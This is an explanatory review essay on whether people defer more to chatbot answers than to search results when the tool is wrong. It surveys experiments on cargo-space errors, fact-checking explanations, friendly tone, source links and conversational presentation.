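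Surveys that compare trust in chatbots with trust in Google are also becoming harder to interpret, because Google now provides AI answers too. In late 2024, Li and Aral ran 11,372 real search queries through Google in each of seven countries. AI summaries appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions and 51% of health queries, but for only 4% of searches for a particular website. In February 2026, 60% of American adults, and 72% of those under 30, said they read such summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries*. Someone who says she trusts Google more than ChatGPT may be thinking of Google's links or of its AI summaries. Researchers would have to ask about links, AI summaries and chatbots separately to find out which.

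## When the tool is wrong, do chatbot users err more than search users?

People rate chatbots and search engines about equally, but ratings don't show how people respond to a wrong answer. A few experiments have randomly assigned people to one tool or the other and scored their work. Chatbot users did about as well as search users on questions the chatbot could answer correctly, and much worse on questions it tended to get wrong. But the search users rarely saw the same mistake, so these results don't prove that chatbots invite more deference.

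### Two cars and a wrong number

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, recruited 90 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants imagined that they ran an urban delivery service and made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV had more cargo space, with the seats folded down, relative to its length, so people could work out the right answer from four measurements.

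One group used a search tool that returned links from Bing. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, then the most advanced OpenAI model that outside researchers could build on. This second tool replied in prose, gave no links and couldn't remember earlier questions. The researchers didn't allow follow-up conversation, so that the groups would differ mainly in the kind of response they got.

People using the language model took an average of 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four pairs, the language model group chose correctly 95.3% of the time and the search engine group 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

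The fifth pair was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose this pair because GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made it seem to have less room than the other vehicle when it had more. On this pair, 47% of the language-model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

Spatharioti's team then went through what the tool had told each of the 51 people in the language-model group.

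| Queries about the last pair | Got a right answer and chose correctly | Got a wrong answer and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 23 |
| Two | 6 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 27 |

All 27 people who got a wrong answer followed it, although with so few people the true rate of over-reliance could plausibly be as low as 87%. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), described the cargo figure as abnormally small, yet nobody who saw it questioned it.

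Whether people saw the error depended on how they asked. Most of the 23 who were misled after one query had pasted in the task's question, while the seven who got a right answer tended to put it in their own words. The 11 people who asked four or more questions never saw the error. If they were also the most careful people in the group, mainly less careful people saw the error, and the 100% rate is higher than it would have been if everyone had seen it.

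Afterwards, both groups rated the reliability of their results highly and almost identically, even though the tool had misled half of one group.

### What the search group saw

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites the car study, as background to its own experiment, as part of the evidence that people who use only chatbots are more prone to over-reliance than people who use search engines. The 93% and 47% figures seem to support that claim, but the search group used the real web, which mostly had the right number, and often landed on pages that compared the two vehicles directly.

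The experiment shows very high over-reliance on a language model, but it can't show whether search users would have followed an equally wrong page less often. The language-model group scored 47% because the tool gave 47% of them (24 out of 51) a right answer. Complete deference could also explain the search group's 93%, if everyone copied the first figures they found and those figures led to the right vehicle 93% of the time. Pogacar and colleagues found that wrong pages do mislead people about medical treatments.

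Search engine users also had more opportunity to check answers. They could open a second page, while language model users had no links and were told to stay within the experiment, so they could only ask the same tool another question.

Spatharioti and her co-authors concede that some participants may have thought their job was to repeat the tool's answer, but point out that random assignment should spread such people evenly between the groups. That's true, but the misunderstanding would cause errors only among chatbot users, because search users get a list of links with no single answer to repeat.

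The search group was also small. The paper's margins of error are consistent with a group of about 29 people, 27 of whom chose correctly. That would mean the analysis covers 80 of the 90 recruits. If most of the missing ten gave up on the slower tool, those who stayed with it were probably more patient than average.

A matched test would put the seats-up figure on one page near the top of the search results. Researchers studying conversational style have come closer to this by planting identical errors in two formats.

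The car study is still useful to anyone choosing between the tools, because in the spring of 2023 people comparing cargo space were much less likely to err with a search engine than with a chatbot, whatever the reason.

### Marking the doubtful numbers

The same team ran a second experiment in which all 120 participants used a language model. The team switched to GPT-3, an older model, because it provides a probability for each word or number it generates. One group saw measurements marked in red if their probability was 50% or lower. A second group also saw green marks on the more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text.

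On the last pair of vehicles, where the tool's first answer was usually wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks alone and 58% of those who saw both colours. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Nineteen people with plain text began both of the last two tasks by asking for the whole comparison at once. The tool's first answer to all 19 was right on the easy pair and wrong on the hard one, but only two of them asked a meaningful follow-up question on each pair. Among people who saw coloured marks and began the same way, 5 out of 24 followed up on the easy pair and 15 out of 31 on the hard one.

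This is good evidence that over-reliance can change, and that a person who accepts a wrong number in plain text may well question it when it is shown in red. But the red marks in this study were unusually informative. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair, so red marks appeared mostly where there was an error. A follow-up question also got a correct answer, whereas in ordinary use it may get the same mistake again.

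The marks changed people's behaviour more than their opinions of the tool. Average ratings of its reliability were 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone, and these differences could be due to chance. Similar highlighting lowered trust ratings in Li and Aral's survey experiment, but participants were not given a task in which they could make errors.

### A summit that ended three days early

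Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, gave 95 Americans copies of either ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, or Google. Each person did three tasks, and the researchers marked each task out of 10. The ChatGPT group reported spending 11.35 minutes in total, and the Google group 18.75 minutes.

| Task | ChatGPT group | Google group |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first woman in space and her age at the time | 10.00 | 8.19 |
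| List five websites for booking a particular flight | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Check three statements from a news article | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average | 8.55 | 8.77 |

The first task shows that people also make mistakes when the tool is right. Google's top result contained the correct answer, but the page mentioned several people and some participants copied the wrong name. Among Google users, less educated participants did worse than those with doctorates. ChatGPT users had only one name to copy, and all of them got it right.

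One statement in the third task was that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit ran from 7 to 15 December. It ended on the 18th. The chatbot confirmed the wrong dates when the researchers asked whether the statement was true, but gave the right ones when they asked when the summit was held. So people who pasted in the claim were likely to have it confirmed, even though the model could produce the correct answer. Search engines have a similar weakness, since pasting a false headline into Google tends to bring up sites that repeat it.

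In the ChatGPT group, 70.8% of people marked the statement as true, which Xu and colleagues attribute to over-reliance and a lack of diligence. That percentage is a share of the whole group, including anyone who asked in a way that got them the right dates, so the rate of over-reliance among people who received the wrong answer may have been higher.

"Lack of diligence" also seems harsh, because the instructions prohibited any other tool and told participants not to rely on their own knowledge. ChatGPT users who followed these rules could check an answer only by asking ChatGPT again. The Google group had the same rules, but a single search gave them several independent pages.

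### Reading the sources or reading the summary

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closer to giving both groups the same material. They asked 80 people, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that crowdworkers had written to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

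One group saw only the claims. Another got ten Wikipedia passages that a retrieval program had selected for each claim. A third got a short explanation of whether the claim was true and why, which ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, had written from the same ten passages. ChatGPT's verdicts were correct 78% of the time.

Overall, people with explanations judged 74% of claims correctly and people with passages 73%, compared with 59% for people who had neither. People with explanations took 1.0 minute per claim, while people with passages took 2.5. The researchers then split the claims by whether the verdict in ChatGPT's explanation was right.

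| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read wrong explanations agreed with them 65% of the time, a direct measure of over-reliance. But people who saw only the claims, and had to guess or rely on memory, got 51% of the same claims wrong, so the explanations added only about 14 percentage points of error. On balance, a wrong explanation overturned 29% of the judgments that would otherwise have been right (14 out of 49 points), while a right explanation corrected 67% of the judgments that would otherwise have been wrong (26 out of 39). Si and colleagues rightly conclude that people tended to trust most explanations,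 but people also resisted the wrong ones noticeably more than the right ones.

Wrong explanations from newer models may be harder to resist. When people reached the right verdict despite a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation labeled a claim false but included facts that supported it. A model that contradicts itself less often would give readers fewer signs that an explanation is wrong.

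This isn't a matched test either, because the passages didn't contain ChatGPT's false verdict. Wikipedia was mostly right, and ChatGPT had misread it. People who read the passages themselves did little better than chance on these claims, which suggests that the claims were hard for everyone. They were also more confident in their judgments, including the wrong ones, than people who read explanations. This fits poorly with the idea that chatbots are what makes people overconfident.

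The group with both the passages and the explanation is the most interesting for deference, because these people could check the claim themselves using evidence on the same screen. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they must have read at least some of that evidence. When the explanation was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, against 54% for people with only the passages. Perhaps the false verdict influenced how they read the evidence, but with 16 people in each group, the gap could also be due to chance.

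Giving people arguments for both sides got rid of the over-reliance, but they also lost most of the benefit on claims where ChatGPT had been right, because they no longer had a verdict to follow.

### Why equal averages prove little

Several other comparisons found no difference between the tools, but they don't settle the question either. In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people do the same kinds of task with Bing and with Bing Chat, which writes an answer and cites its sources. People needed less effort with Bing Chat, had a better experience and found it no less credible. Yazan and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that people did equally well with both across 24 tasks but felt more successful with Bing Chat.

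An equal average can hide a large difference on the questions where the chatbot is wrong, as it did in Si's experiment. The car study gives an idea of how few such questions it takes. Language-model users were 3 points ahead on easy pairs and 46 points behind on the hard one. If a share *p* of all questions were hard, the two groups would tie when:

3 × (1 − p) = 46 × p, so p = 6%

The 3-point lead may be due to chance, so this is only an illustration. If about one question in 16 were hard, a researcher who looked only at the average would report that the tools were equally good and miss that nearly everyone followed the chatbot's mistakes.

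Averages are the right measure of whether people end up worse informed, which is a different question from whether they err more when the tool is wrong. In a randomized trial reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people researched issues that concerned British voters, and those who used a chatbot (GPT-4, Claude or Mistral) learned as much as those who used an internet search engine. If the chatbots had made many errors and users had believed them all, the gain should have been smaller. *Blending Queries and Conversations*, in which people had both tools for health questions, also found no significant decline in performance compared with web search alone. People who switched from the chat to the search engine mostly did so to verify something, so at least some of them used search to check the chatbot.

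A 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues also describe, had a less reassuring result. People answered medical questions with access to outside sources, and some also had a language model. Those with the model checked less and got fewer answers right than those without it. Searching the web improved their accuracy, but not to the level of the group without the model. Allowing other tools is more realistic than forbidding them, because anyone with a chatbot also has a search engine. The size of the gap must still depend on how often the model was wrong.

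### When people follow too little

In a University of Oxford trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues reported in 2025, 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios from a set of ten. They had to say what might be causing the symptoms and what to do about them. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used any source they liked.

On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the people who chose their own source. They would have done far better at naming the condition if they had typed in the whole scenario and copied the reply. Instead, they often left out important details, and when a model suggested a relevant condition, they often failed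 to include it in their answer.

So on diagnosis these users mostly followed the model too little, which resembles the trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. But the users may not have been sceptical. A person who describes half of her symptoms, gets a poor answer and acts on it has deferred completely, and would still count among those who did worse than the model.

### How much of this survives newer models?

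Every head-to-head comparison described here used a model that is now outdated. The car, Copenhagen and Wikipedia studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and the Oxford trial used models from 2024. Current models probably avoid many of the particular errors those models made. When Yazan and colleagues designed their 2026 experiment with GPT-4.1, itself no longer a leading model, they planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly. They found that newer models got most of them right, so they had to write five of their six questions themselves.

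How people respond to errors may change more slowly. In that experiment, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown beside a chatbot's answer with working links. Three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could open Google's results with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They still relied on the chatbot too much. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person rather than the answer, as some checked regardless and others trusted the chatbot by default.

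More surprisingly, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search were not. This may be because the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer from search results for each question. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths, it named the malaria mosquito, which is a group of species. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India. Someone who doubted the chatbot and checked Google could easily have found the same wrong answer there.

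This experiment comes close to putting the same error in both tools, lacking only a group of people who see just the search results. It therefore shows that people over-rely on a chatbot even when a search engine is one click away, but not that they would have done better with the search engine alone.

The results may also understate over-reliance. The researchers excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they didn't seem to be making an effort. That's a sensible rule for cleaning survey data, but it may also have removed some of the most deferential users.

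Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, used more recent models but didn't study errors. Residents of New York and New Jersey chose a live event from a catalogue of several thousand, with a chance of winning tickets to it. People who could use only a chat interface often took one of the first suggestions, and they valued their chosen events less than people with menus and filters did. They also spent 26% more time, whereas chat users in the car study spent less. Results didn't differ significantly between the older gpt-4.1-mini and the newer gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4.

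There was no right answer here, so taking an early suggestion can't count as over-reliance, and people do much the same with the top links in a search engine. But the result suggests that a better model won't by itself make people examine its suggestions more carefully. The exception was people looking for a particular artist, venue or team. They did as well with the chat as with the menus, perhaps because they could tell at once whether a suggestion was the one they wanted.

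## Does a single synthesized answer make people check less?

In the car study, all 27 people who got the wrong cargo figure from the chatbot followed it. Critics such as Shah and Bender would blame the format, because a single answer leaves users with nothing to compare it with. Suppose someone wants to know whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps low back pain. A search engine might show a hospital's page alongside one from a clinic that sells the treatment. The searcher can see who published each page, may notice that the pages disagree, and has to choose which to read. A chatbot user gets one paragraph that combines whatever the model learned or found.

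Comparing sources is therefore part of using a search engine, whereas with a chatbot it is a separate job that the user can skip. Biswas and Lin point to research that treats looking for evidence as a choice, which people weigh against the time and effort it takes. Put crudely, checking is worthwhile if:

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals this × cost of acting on the mistake > effort of checking

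A single synthesized answer makes checking take more effort, because the user has to find a second source. It may also make an error seem less likely, because no conflicting answer is visible. Only the second effect involves extra trust. Someone who would have to open three more tabs may skip the check without trusting the chatbot any more than Google. People also can't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking.

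A synthesized answer also mixes claims from different sources. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?*, Capra and Arguello (2023) watched ten people research three topics with a search engine and a chat tool side by side. Some ignored the chat, some used it for quick questions, and others started with it for an overview. *Blending Queries and Conversations* describes a worry from this research called "trust transference", in which people trusted unfamiliar claims from the chat when these appeared next to facts they already knew. On a results page, the familiar fact and the unfamiliar claim might well come from different sites. The study was too small to show how common the problem is.

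### The same facts in two formats

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun came closest to isolating the effect of the answer's format, in seven experiments with 10,462 participants published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. In most of them, people used either a chatbot or ordinary Google results to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, for as long as they liked. They then wrote advice to a friend. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad 2025) reports that the chatbot users felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice. Their advice was also shorter, less factual and more generic.

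To test whether chatbot users had simply received less information, the researchers ran one experiment in which both groups saw identical facts. In another, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary results and others an AI Overview. Chatbot and AI Overview users still came away with shallower knowledge. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), attributes this to the summary format, which keeps people from finding and combining sources themselves.

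This is good evidence that the format affects how deeply people learn, but not that it affects how much they defer. The researchers measured the quality of the advice people wrote, not whether they caught mistakes, and someone who wrote thin advice may still have doubted much of what she read. One result even suggests that chatbot users should be more inclined to check. They felt they had learned less, which is a good reason to look further before acting. In Fisher's experiments, by contrast, people who looked up explanations online went on to overrate their own knowledge.

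The experiment most relevant to checking used a version of GPT that added live web links to its answers. Melumad reports that people who had read the summary weren't motivated to explore the sources, and that their knowledge remained shallower than that of people who used standard Google. This fits the idea that a finished answer makes further reading seem unnecessary. However, the participants had little at stake. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their payment didn't depend on the quality of their advice. People who planned to act on the answer might read further.

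The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 people who didn't know which tool the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), these readers found the chatbot-based advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. So even if chatbot users defer to the summary, friends who get advice based on it may defer less.

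### Fewer pages, but no worse results

Reading fewer pages is a mistake only if the unread ones would have changed the user's mind. In *A new era of online search?*, Kaiser and co-authors (2025) had people choose the best of several options using either Google or ChatGPT, and let both groups open other websites. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, ChatGPT users visited fewer sites but performed no worse. The extra pages seem to have been mostly unnecessary on tasks like these, but the average result doesn't show what ChatGPT users would have done if it had given them a wrong answer.

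Counting the pages people open also exaggerates the difference in checking. A Google user who opens three pages needs the first to get an answer and uses only the other two to check it. A ChatGPT user already has an answer, so one who opens two pages has checked just as much.

Comparing clicks on Google pages with and without AI summaries would raise the same problem, and the two sets of pages would also come from different kinds of searches. Li and Aral found that Google shows summaries far more often for questions than for searches for a particular website. People looking for a website have to click to get there, while people with a question may find the answer in an ordinary snippet. Pages with summaries would therefore probably get fewer clicks even if the summaries had no effect. A useful comparison would show results for the same queries with and without a summary, ideally to people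 assigned at random.

Chatbots may not reduce browsing. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which examines how chatbot use interacts with search and browsing in everyday settings, reports findings consistent with chatbot users exploring more, along with a shift in which parts of the web get attention. But curious people may simply be more likely to use chatbots. Exploring also isn't the same as checking, since a person can visit twenty new sites without returning to the claim the chatbot got wrong.

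### Twenty-two people with both tools

In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, 22 people each answered four yes-or-no health questions, with a search engine on the left of the screen and a GPT-3.5 chat tool on the right. They could use either or both, and talked through what they were doing. The chat tool gave no sources.

Search engine users often judged a page by its publisher, and some rejected pages as too old, but chat users could do neither. In the 17 tasks done with the chat alone, the researchers recorded only one instance of checking, when a participant asked the chat for supporting studies. Yet chat-only answers were right 76% of the time, compared with 77% for search alone.

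That near-tie is misleading, because 13 of the 17 chat-only tasks were on the two easy questions. Afterwards, nearly everyone knew that dental sealants prevent decay and that melatonin helps with jet lag, but far fewer knew that antioxidants don't help female subfertility or that traction doesn't help back pain. The last column of the table isn't in the paper but is calculated from its counts.

| Tools used | Tasks | Judged a source by its origin | Correct overall | Correct on the two hard questions |
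|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 26 | 16 | 77% | 5 or 6 of 11 |
| Chat only | 17 | 0 | 76% | 0 or 1 of 4 |
| Both | 45 | 27 | 47% | 5 or 6 of 29 |

Four tasks are far too few to show that relying on the chat alone misled people. But they do mean the 76% figure is not reassuring, because it comes almost entirely from questions that hardly needed checking.

The bottom row is more surprising because people who used both tools looked at sources often but answered the two hard questions correctly in at most 6 of 29 tasks. Before using either tool, participants had answered these questions correctly 61% of the time, mostly by guessing. Across all tasks, checking sources had almost no correlation with being right (0.03, where 1 would be perfect).

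People tend to check when they are unsure, which can hide a real benefit of checking. But the checks may have been poor. Neither hard question was about a treatment that works, and search results tend to present treatments as helpful, as Pogacar's team noted. Someone who doubted the chat's "yes" and searched the web could easily have found another "yes".

### Who opens another page?

In the 199-person experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a browser extension recorded which pages people opened, though not what they read there. This is still much better than asking people afterwards whether they checked.

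Most participants either checked every time or never did. Not counting chatbots and AI summaries, 82 people opened at least one web page for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened any. Afterwards, many wrote that they had looked for agreement between sources, and several preferred the search results when sources conflicted. But one person wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

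People were no more likely to open another page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They had little way of knowing when to check, because the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, and all the links worked. A single wrong answer, whether from a chatbot or a calculator, often gives no sign that it needs checking, but a contradiction between two search results does. However, the experiment had no group who saw only search results, so it can't show that a list would have prompted more checking.

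People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages. They did better than less trusting people when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that existing trust drives the decision to check. But they measured trust at the end, after people who checked could have discovered that the chatbot was often wrong, so checking may also have lowered trust.

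Some participants relied too little on the chatbot. Participants who rated a question as hard for the chatbot were much less likely to agree with its answer, even when the answer was right. But they gave this rating after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first and then decided the question must have been hard for it.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who said they were more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it. Mercier's account would predict that familiarity helps people spot errors. But average familiarity was only about 2 on a scale of 1 to 7, so few of these people were experts. Perhaps they knew just enough for the wrong answer to sound familiar. Many people have heard that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal, which makes the malaria mosquito a tempting answer to the question about the deadliest man-eater.

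Yazan and colleagues suggest checking chatbots with other AI tools, because people who used such tools were more accurate. Their analysis gives little reason to expect this to catch errors. People who often consulted other AI tools did better overall, but no better on the questions where they consulted them more than usual. Perhaps people who use several AI tools are better at such questions anyway. When the chatbot was wrong, the apparent benefit of other AI tools could have been due to chance.

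### Friendliness and the decision to check

Half of the participants saw a friendlier version of each answer that contained the same facts. The researchers had the model rewrite the neutral text with emojis and emotional words. They added "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the topic further at the end.

The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but it didn't detectably change whether they checked. If friendliness increases over-reliance, it probably does so by changing how people weigh what they find rather than whether they check.

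The paper presents this as an effect specific to wrong answers, but the data support that only weakly. Friendliness raised agreement with right answers by almost as much, though that increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Friendliness may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. It also did not significantly reduce the number of right answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so the friendly chatbot may partly have moved people from one wrong option to another.

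### Checking in real conversations

Biswas and Lin found an overall rate of checking and challenging of 28.7% in chat logs, but this behaviour was similarly concentrated in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable claims, the most sceptical tenth had rates above 70%. Such conversations were more common when people asked for technical help (14.0%) than when they asked for help with writing (5.2%).

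The pattern could reflect the person or the task. Someone whose printer still doesn't work after three suggestions will object to the fourth, however trusting she is. No matching experiment has given these users a list of links instead, so we can't tell from the logs whether the single answer made them less likely to doubt it.

The logs are also a poor guide to what users believe. A user who asks for a source may already believe the claim and need something to cite, while one who changes the subject may have given up on the chatbot. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the language model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed, so the true rate could be higher. About two thirds of the replies came from conversations users chose to share publicly, and people may be especially keen to share a chatbot's mistakes.

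### Links that nobody opens

Showing sources may not be enough to make people check a single answer. The chatbot in the 199-person experiment always supplied links, but Yazan and colleagues report that these accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened, or about 20 of roughly 2,000 visits. People who wanted to check mostly searched for themselves.

People who ignore a chatbot's links may be right to do so, because the links show only the evidence the chatbot selected. But they won't notice when a linked page doesn't support the claim beside the link.

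For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the Edge browser. One task was to find the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient. The students knew that chatbots make things up, and commonly said they would check anything with real consequences. Yet they found the links reassuring without opening any, especially when the answer seemed plausible. In Li and Aral's survey experiment, broken links raised trust about as much as working ones, which suggests that this isn't limited to students.

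One student who asked about the drawbacks of thyme judged a link reliable because it had a ".org.uk" address and seemed to belong to a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the site was about, it turned out to offer training in how to talk to people in distress, with "sage and thyme" as a memory aid. The student became less sure of the answer, but still thought it likely that thyme could cause bleeding, because the claim sounded logical.

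The researchers suspect that students bring the habit from academic work, where the citations they see are usually accurate. That is plausible, and it would mean that students trust citations more than most people do. All 20 students came from one university, and the study didn't measure how often they accepted false claims.

In the logs, however, answers that contained a web address were more likely than other answers to draw both requests for support and objections. This doesn't necessarily mean that links make people sceptical. A user who keeps demanding evidence is more likely to get a link, and may keep demanding evidence after getting one.

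An answer can also use a phrase like "studies show" without giving the reader a source to open. Biswas and Lin detected phrases that appeal to research, reports or experts in 31.9% of answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The real gap was smaller, because some of those phrases were false detections and the published records had lost some of the links that users originally saw.

### Ten answers instead of one

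Another remedy is to show several answers at once, so that chatbot users can see disagreement as search users do. A language model's output is partly random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Chatbots usually show one of these answers, although Bard, an early Google chatbot, could show three.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested three formats on 19 people, nearly all graduate students. Each person saw, in varying order, one answer from GPT-4, ten answers, and ten answers with coloured highlighting to make similarities easier to spot. After each format, they rated how much they trusted the model and how human it seemed. The researchers found no statistically significant differences, but this is weak evidence that format has no effect, because so few people took part and their answers were spread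 across four different questions.

The interviews show how the remedy might fail. Some participants compared the answers and took agreement between them as a sign that the model was reliable. But ten answers from one model can all repeat the same error because they aren't independent.

One question was a logic puzzle that asked which of three people has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, while Olive has a sister. Keira is the eldest in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The answer is Clarissa, but in a set of ten answers printed in the paper, eight begin by naming Keira, so a user who went with the majority would get it wrong. Someone who saw only one of the ten would have had an 80% chance of seeing one that began with Keira, and no sign that the model ever produced a different answer.

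So disagreement among the answers is a useful warning, even when the majority is wrong. But it doesn't always lower trust. One participant saw ten answers about who invented the lightbulb and thought the variety showed how knowledgeable the model was, whether or not all the facts were true.

Disagreement may work better when someone builds it in deliberately. Si and co-authors did this by having ChatGPT argue both sides of a claim, but people then lost most of the benefit ChatGPT gave them when it was right. A list of links has the same drawback, because a reader who sees two opposing pages still has to work out which to believe.

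### When the check leads back to the same pages

Chatbots and search engines differed more in the early studies than they do now. GPT-3.5 answered from what it had learned in training, and it gave no links in the car study or in the health study with both tools. Many chatbots now search the web before answering. Copilot, for instance, runs a Bing search and writes its answer from the results. Search engines also now put AI summaries above their results.

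Whether a web search is an independent check on a chatbot's answer depends on where the error came from. An ordinary search will probably expose the error if the chatbot invented a fact or misread a page, as it would have exposed the seats-up cargo figure. But if the chatbot repeated a mistake that is common on the web, as in the 199-person experiment, the search is likely to confirm it. As chatbots draw more on the web, mistakes copied from it may make up a larger share of their errors.

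Many of the students in the Copilot study would have checked its answers with a search engine, even though they thought Copilot was summarising search results. Seymour and colleagues ask how useful such a check is, yet they also suggest adding a button that opens the user's question in a search engine. The button would help when the chatbot has misread a page, but the 199-person experiment had such a button and over-reliance persisted.

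Checking a chatbot's answer without using more AI now takes some effort. At first, that button opened a plain version of the search engine DuckDuckGo, which has no AI summaries. Participants in a pilot test ignored it and went to Google, and the researchers then changed the button to open Google's "web" tab, which lists links without an AI summary. Outside an experiment, someone who doubts a chatbot and searches on Google may first see another synthesized answer, possibly drawn from the same pages.

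## Does a conversational, first-person voice make false answers more believable?

Critics also blame the way chatbots talk. ELIZA, the program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, picked out keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's own words into a question or a prompt to say more. *Humanizing Machines* (Xiao, Ng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the "ELIZA effect" as the way simple cues in language can draw deep emotional responses from people. An emotional response is different from a belief, though, and ELIZA mostly asked questions, so it made few claims that anyone could wrongly accept.

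In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply human social rules to computers. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, describe this habit as subconscious and automatic, citing politeness and gender stereotypes as examples. In a 1999 experiment by Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney, people rated a computer more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, write that even technical experts automatically attribute human traits to technology.

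Politeness can raise the trust people report without changing what they believe, so social habits can explain deference only if they include a rule about truth. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed such a rule, that people in conversation expect each other to try to be truthful. If a chatbot's replies trigger that expectation, users may doubt them less than they would doubt the same words on a web page.

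A conversational voice has several features that designers can change separately. The answer comes as a turn in a dialogue, the chatbot calls itself "I", and its tone is usually warm. Researchers have tested each feature and found quite different results, though critics often treat them as one.

### The same mistakes in three formats

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested the dialogue format in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* by presenting identical text in three ways. In their first experiment, 556 people in the United Kingdom received answers to six general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank. Some read a mock Wikipedia page, while others watched a video of either ChatGPT typing the answer or Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking it.

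Each person got three accurate answers and three flawed ones. Each flawed answer contained two to four errors, including contradictions that people could spot without knowing the subject. One answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but explained that this would keep the wolf from noticing them.

Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was, and the researchers compared discernment, the gap between ratings of accurate and flawed answers. A second experiment, with 666 people, used four of the six questions and removed the brand names for half the participants. The table gives p-values, the chance of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two formats were equal. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

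| Difference in discernment | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant worse than encyclopedia | p < 0.001 | p = 0.008 |
| Chatbot worse than encyclopedia | p = 0.212 | p = 0.029 |
| Voice assistant worse than chatbot | p = 0.02 | p = 0.665 |

People who listened were worse than encyclopedia readers at telling accurate answers from flawed ones in both experiments. People who watched the chatbot were significantly worse only in the second experiment. The paper's abstract describes both conversational formats as worse without mentioning that difference.

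The two chatbot results are compatible, because a small effect will often miss significance in a single experiment. The second result also confirmed a prediction that the researchers had registered in advance, after seeing a hint of the effect in the first experiment. Dropping two questions between experiments doesn't explain the second result. On one of the dropped questions, about the number of bones in the human body, the chatbot and voice groups had rated the flawed answer slightly higher than the accurate one. Removing it should have made those groups look better at telling accurate answers from flawed ones.

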